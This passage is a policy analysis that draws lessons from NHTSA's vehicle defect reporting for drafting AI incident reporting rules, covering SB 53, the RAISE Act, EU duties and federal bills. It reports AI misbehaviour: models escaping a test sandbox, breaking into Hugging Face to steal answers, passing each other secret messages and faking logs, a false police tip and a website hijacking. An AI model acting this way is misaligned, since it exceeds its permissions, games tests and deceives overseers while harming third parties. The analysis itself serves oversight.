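| Property damage claims | Aggregate counts | Incident-level reports |
| Dealers' field reports | Aggregate counts | Incident-level reports, sent monthly |
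| Consumer complaints | Aggregate counts | No longer required |
| Warranty claims | Aggregate counts | Aggregate counts without free repair campaigns |
| Vehicles covered | Ten model years | 15 model years |
| Internal safety evaluations | Not required | A list every two months |

The last change, a list of the problems each company was examining, would go furthest. NHTSA estimated that even with the other changes, it would receive individual records for less than 10% of the complaints, repairs and other reports that might first reveal a defect. The list would let the agency benefit from each company's own analysis of the rest.

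The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade group, objected to much of the plan in a letter (Auto Innovators, 2024). It argued that early warning reports were meant to give NHTSA raw data quickly, and that the agency now wanted companies to analyze and update those data indefinitely. It warned that useful reports could get lost among millions of new documents, and that engineers would spend time on paperwork instead of looking for defects. It also said that dropping the complaint counts would save little because companies had automated them years ago, and complained that NHTSA had not estimated the costs.

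NHTSA's own figures lend some support to the worry about volume. The agency expected the number of reported claims to more than double, and it was already following up on only a small share of the injury reports. It responds that companies would send the supporting documents automatically, in a form that software could search.

The group objected most strongly to the list of internal evaluations. In an appendix, Auto Innovators pointed out that NHTSA had considered requiring reports on internal investigations in 2001. The agency dropped the idea after manufacturers said that it was hard to define when an investigation begins and that a reporting duty might discourage them from starting one. A concern may look like a minor quality problem at first and turn out to be dangerous. NHTSA has required such lists from Hyundai, Kia and Daimler Trucks, but in individual settlements with terms adapted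 to each company.

The GM case shows the problem of definition. Anton Valukas, the lawyer GM hired to investigate the switch, found that its engineers had treated the stalling as a matter of customer convenience, so a list limited to safety evaluations might have left the stalling out in 2005. Such a list would more likely have included GM's later inquiries into why the air bags had not inflated.

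### The rule and the staff in 2026

NHTSA said in 2023 that it expected to propose the changes as regulations. It had not done so when the carmakers wrote in February 2024, and its cost estimates a year later were still for the existing rule. No proposal appears to have followed by December 2026. Congress had asked only for a study, and the agency was behind on rules that Congress had ordered. In December 2024 it still had 19 of these to finish, according to Legis1's *NHTSA Facing Implementation Backlog On Mandated Safety Rules* (2026).

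After the GM scandal, NHTSA's defects office grew from 54 full-time employees in 2016 to 88 in 2021 (Automotive Report, *Audit finds National Highway Traffic Safety Administration auto safety defect probes take too long*). According to Insurance Journal's *Report Says NHTSA Fails to Meet Internal Timelines in Defect Probes* (2023), the agency wanted 26 more in 2023, and auditors had found that 26 of 27 investigations in a sample from 2018 and 2019 missed its own deadlines. Sophie Shulman, the deputy administrator, replied that NHTSA does not wait for an investigation to close before it makes a manufacturer fix a defect.

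The agency has since shrunk from a peak of 790 staff in 2024 to 554 in January 2026, according to Legis1. There seems to be no public figure for the defects office alone. If that office lost staff at the same rate as the rest of NHTSA after 2021, it would have about 60 people left, close to its size in 2016.

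## Drafting an AI reporting rule on the same pattern

Three US states and the European Union have passed laws that require AI developers to report some incidents, but none copied the vehicle rule. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*. Illinois followed in July with SB 315, which Dunne (2026) describes as the third in an apparently coordinated set. In Europe, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had to report serious incidents since August 2025. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares these laws and notes that most leading developers have signed a Code of Practice that spells out the European duties.

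At least two bills in Congress address AI incident reporting. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The act would override state rules on incident reporting. A shorter bill from June, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), covers only reporting. According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), no AI bill that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September. Neither the FRONTIER Act nor the AI Incident Reporting Act appears to have become law by December.

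| Law or bill | Status in December 2026 | Who receives reports | Usual deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force | California Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |
| RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | New York Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| SB 315 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Illinois Emergency Management Agency and attorney general | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | In force; enforceable since August 2026 | European AI Office | 2 to 15 days |
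| FRONTIER Act | Bill | US Department of Commerce | 72 hours |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Bill | US Department of Commerce | 7 days |

### What triggers a report

A vehicle maker must report any claim that a defect in its product killed or injured someone, whether or not the claim has merit. The three states instead require reports of a "critical safety incident", which they all define in the same way. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), it means one of four things:

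- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materializes, meaning that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
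- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk"

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to his death. A claim-based rule would require OpenAI to report such a lawsuit, but SB 53 almost certainly does not. One death is far below the law's threshold for a catastrophe, nobody stole the model, and it did not deceive OpenAI. The law does not define the remaining category, "loss of control", but applying it to a chatbot answering a user's messages in the ordinary way would be a stretch.

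The best argument for copying the claim trigger is that a company can apply it without deciding what caused the harm. A regulator can read about lawsuits in the news, but without such a rule it would not see demand letters and private settlements. The drawback is that some claims will be mistaken, because some of a popular chatbot's users will die for unrelated reasons and some of their families will blame the chatbot. The regulator's staff would have to sort the claims, as NHTSA's staff do.

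A claim trigger misses incidents in which nobody has a claim to make. In July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic disclosed this in October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. The tip was marked as spam and injured no one, so neither a claim-based rule nor SB 53 would have required a report. Only Anthropic's own monitoring could reveal the incident, and that took about two months.

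Copying the TREAD Act's exemption for information that a company does not possess would be dangerous in cases like this, because an AI developer could avoid reporting its models' unauthorized actions by not looking for them.

A more serious incident occurred that summer while OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model in a sandbox, a computing environment without internet access. The models escaped through an unknown software flaw and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to the test. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) concluded that SB 53 arguably did not apply. Because nobody was hurt, only the law's deception category could have covered the incident, and the public did not yet know whether the models had tried to hide what they were doing. California's Office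 of Emergency Services told legislators on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news outlet.

Later evidence weakens that conclusion. At the end of August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, found that the models had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, which looks much like deception. The state could still say that the incident did not demonstrate a materially higher catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena object to having to settle such questions before anyone reports, because reports are meant to provide the information needed to settle them. NHTSA gave much the same reason for accepting unproven claims.

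The Office of Emergency Services defends the narrow trigger, saying the law was not meant to make AI companies report every cybersecurity incident. But OpenAI, which had once opposed the law, asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

Here is how each trigger would probably apply to the three cases:

| Trigger | Lawsuit over one death | False police tip | Hugging Face breach |
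|---|---|---|---|
| Claim-based rule | Yes | No | Only if Hugging Face demanded compensation |
| SB 53 | No | No | No, according to the state |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, if the model contributed to the death | No | Probably, as a serious cybersecurity breach |
| FRONTIER Act | No | Doubtful | Probably, as a loss of control |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | No | Doubtful | Probably, as unauthorized access |

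The two bills come closer than SB 53 to covering dangerous behavior that has not yet hurt anyone. The AI Incident Reporting Act would cover near misses when only luck or someone outside the company prevented serious harm. But neither bill would cover the lawsuit, so a rule meant to cover both kinds of case needs a claim trigger as well as a list of reportable events.

### Who reports

NHTSA requires much more reporting from carmakers than from parts suppliers because owners complain to the carmaker. SB 53 instead puts the duty on the supplier, the company that trains a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, even when people use the model through another company's app. The app's maker may receive all the complaints, but it has no duty to report them. Although every developer above the computing threshold must report, California can fine only those with annual revenue above $500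 million.

Regulating a few large developers costs little and spares the state from handling many reports from small firms, a burden that also worried NHTSA. But the companies that train models may not hear about much of the harm. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) examines reporting in nine industries, not including motor vehicles, and finds that extra sources often add information. In one study of aircraft striking wildlife, most reports to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) came through one central system. Air traffic staff contributed another 7% of the reports and added details to a further 7% that others had also filed.

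European law reaches further down the supply chain. Article 73 of the AI Act separately requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national regulators. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), developers that have signed the Code must also watch the media and incident databases, and give users and downstream companies a way to report problems to them. A US rule could simply require large app makers to report claims about their own products and name the model involved.

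### What to count

Carmakers report how many vehicles they have built, so NHTSA can calculate a rate of claims. SB 53 does not require any comparable measure of exposure. A report to California needs only the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved the company's internal use of the model.

Usage volume is the obvious substitute for production, but a drafter has to decide how to measure it. In this invented example, two chatbots have prompted claims of self-harm:

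| Chatbot | Claims | Conversations | Users | Claims per 100 million conversations | Claims per million users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 2 billion | 50 million | 2 | 0.8 |
| B | 10 | 100 million | 20 million | 10 | 0.5 |

B looks five times as dangerous per conversation, but A looks worse per user, because A's users talk to it much more. Both measures are valid, and a regulator would want both. For AI agents, it might want the number of tasks or hours of operation instead. Developers of hosted models can take such figures from their logs, so the figures could measure use better than vehicle production does. Developers will object that the figures are commercially sensitive. For models that people download and run on their own computers, nobody has a complete count of use.

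Deciding what counts as one product is also hard. A 2005 Cobalt kept the same ignition switch until someone replaced it, but a developer can change a chatbot's instructions, safety filters or tools overnight without changing its name. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests, so a report naming only "GPT-5.6 Sol" would have suggested the public version had done the same thing. A useful report would give the exact model version, the date, the safeguards in place and the tools the model could use.

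Component codes do not transfer well either, because engineers usually cannot trace a harmful answer to one part of a neural network. A rule could instead sort reports by type of harm, such as self-harm, fraud or unauthorized access to computers, but the regulator would then learn what went wrong without learning why. Such a rule could also repeat the mistake with GM's ignition switch, which had no code of its own, unless each report included a written description and the regulator updated the categories often.

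### How fast to report

Early warning reports are due 60 days after the end of each quarter. AI incident laws set deadlines of days or hours, as does NHTSA's own rule for automated driving. That rule, the Standing General Order first issued in June 2021, requires companies to report certain crashes in which an automated driving or driver assistance system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. Companies must report these crashes even if nobody has made a claim, and they do not have to decide whether the software was at fault.

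At first companies had one day to report the most serious crashes and ten days to update the report. In June 2025 NHTSA extended the one-day deadline to five days. It also stopped requiring reports of driver assistance crashes that were reportable only because a vehicle needed towing, and set a $1,000 damage threshold for minor crashes of automated vehicles. NHTSA still gets leads from the reports, and used them in a 2026 investigation of Avride, a self-driving car company.

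The order is a closer model for AI than the quarterly reports, but it has two weaknesses that an AI rule could easily share. Companies do not have to report how many miles their systems drive, so the crash counts cannot be turned into crash rates. And a company whose cars automatically send it crash data will learn of more crashes, and report more, than one that waits for customers to call. Similarly, an AI developer that monitors its models closely would report more harms than a careless one, and so would look worse.

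It also matters when the reporting deadline starts to run. SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A company that takes a month to decide whether an event qualifies could argue that it had not yet discovered an incident. The RAISE Act makes that argument harder because, according to the insurance research publisher IRMI, its 72 hours can also run from when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. But neither deadline helps if the developer notices nothing, as happened for weeks with the Philadelphia tip.

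Short deadlines can take up engineers' time during an emergency and produce reports full of guesses. Arnold and Llerena suggest a brief notice at first and a fuller report once the incident is over. The EU Code similarly calls for updates at least every four weeks and a final report, including the root cause, within 60 days of resolution. Quarterly reporting would still suit usage figures and counts of minor complaints, which are useful mainly for spotting trends.

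### What to keep secret

NHTSA publishes death and injury claims, but California exempts all critical safety incident reports from public records requests. From January 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary with "anonymized and aggregated information". New York's first summary is not due until 2028.

As a result, the public does not know whether any developer has filed a report. The state's reporting page, Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, gives no count of reports. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

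AI developers have a better argument for secrecy than carmakers did, because a description of how a model broke into a server could help someone do it again, while a report that a Cobalt stalls can't be misused. But that only justifies withholding technical details, not the fact that an incident happened. Anonymizing the reports may not work, because if only a handful of companies file, readers will easily guess the company from a detailed summary and learn little from a vague one. A rule closer to NHTSA's compromise would publish the developer, date, type of harm and outcome, and withhold the method.

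### Who reads the reports, and what they can do

NHTSA can follow up a report by demanding documents and can order a recall if it proves a defect. The Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports and may pass them to other agencies, but SB 53 gives it no power to demand more information. Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty, of up to $1 million per violation. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes California's approach as trusting companies to disclose evidence and having government check it, but the law provides for little checking of incident reports.

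A regulator with NHTSA's powers would not have had to accept the terms under which METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI let them examine 18 days of activity, although it had detected irregularities weeks earlier. They also had to agree not to assess how well the company had responded.

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would not give the Commerce Department subpoena power over incidents either. The AI Incident Reporting Act would give it that power, with fines of up to $2 million a day, but only to check whether companies had reported properly. Government agencies could not use the reports to regulate the developer or take action against it, except to enforce the reporting duty or deal with a danger. Illinois will require annual outside audits from 2028, but METR points out that these check whether a developer followed its procedures, not whether its models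 are safe.

Even a regulator that could investigate would have trouble ordering the equivalent of a recall. Withdrawing or repairing a hosted model is easier than recalling a car, because the developer can do it for every user at once, but a model that people have already downloaded can't be retrieved. The bigger problem in the United States is that the law has no equivalent of the defect test for car parts to apply to an AI model that sometimes gives harmful answers. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a model, but only over an imminent catastrophic risk. The EU has gone further. Its AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents, evaluate a general-purpose model, ask its developer to withdraw or recall it, and fine a developer that refuses.

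The agency also has to read the reports, so after the GM case a drafter would do well to set staffing and review deadlines for it, along with reporting deadlines for companies. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes as an advantage of New York's law that the regulator can write detailed rules. California's agency must wait for the legislature to change the definitions.

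### Reporting without punishment

Aviation uses a different model, in which pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers can send confidential reports of mistakes and near misses to NASA, which removes their names. The FAA, which regulates airlines, generally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported within ten days. People will admit to mistakes under this system that they would leave out of a report to a regulator that might fine them.

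Wei and Heim found that few systems both encourage learning and hold companies accountable, because the two goals call for opposite designs. The early warning rule is mainly for accountability, and Honda's unreported claims show what can happen when a company sees little benefit in reporting. But confidential reports would not replace the rule, because an engineer at an AI company may need the company's permission to share the relevant logs, whereas a pilot can describe a near miss from memory. SB 53 protects certain employees who report serious dangers or violations of the law. That helps with deliberate concealment but does little to encourage reports of ordinary mistakes.

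Several voluntary public databases already exist, such as the AI Incident Database, and they require nothing of companies. Wei and Heim note that these databases rely mostly on submissions from civil society and often lack the details needed to learn from an incident. Voluntary disclosure by companies has worked better at times. OpenAI published its account of the Hugging Face breach although California did not require a report. But according to Mission Local, agents linked to OpenAI hijacked a German website in an earlier incident in May, which became public only when Reuters reported it in September. A company that discloses voluntarily also attracts more scrutiny than a competitor that keeps quiet.

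A hybrid system would require companies to report deaths, injuries and unauthorized actions by their models, and would let employees report near misses in confidence to a separate body with no power to punish. The FAA runs at least eight voluntary programs for different groups of workers alongside its mandatory rules. With two organizations collecting reports, however, each may hold only part of the evidence about the same fault. They would need a common format for model versions and types of harm, and a way to match reports without revealing who sent them.
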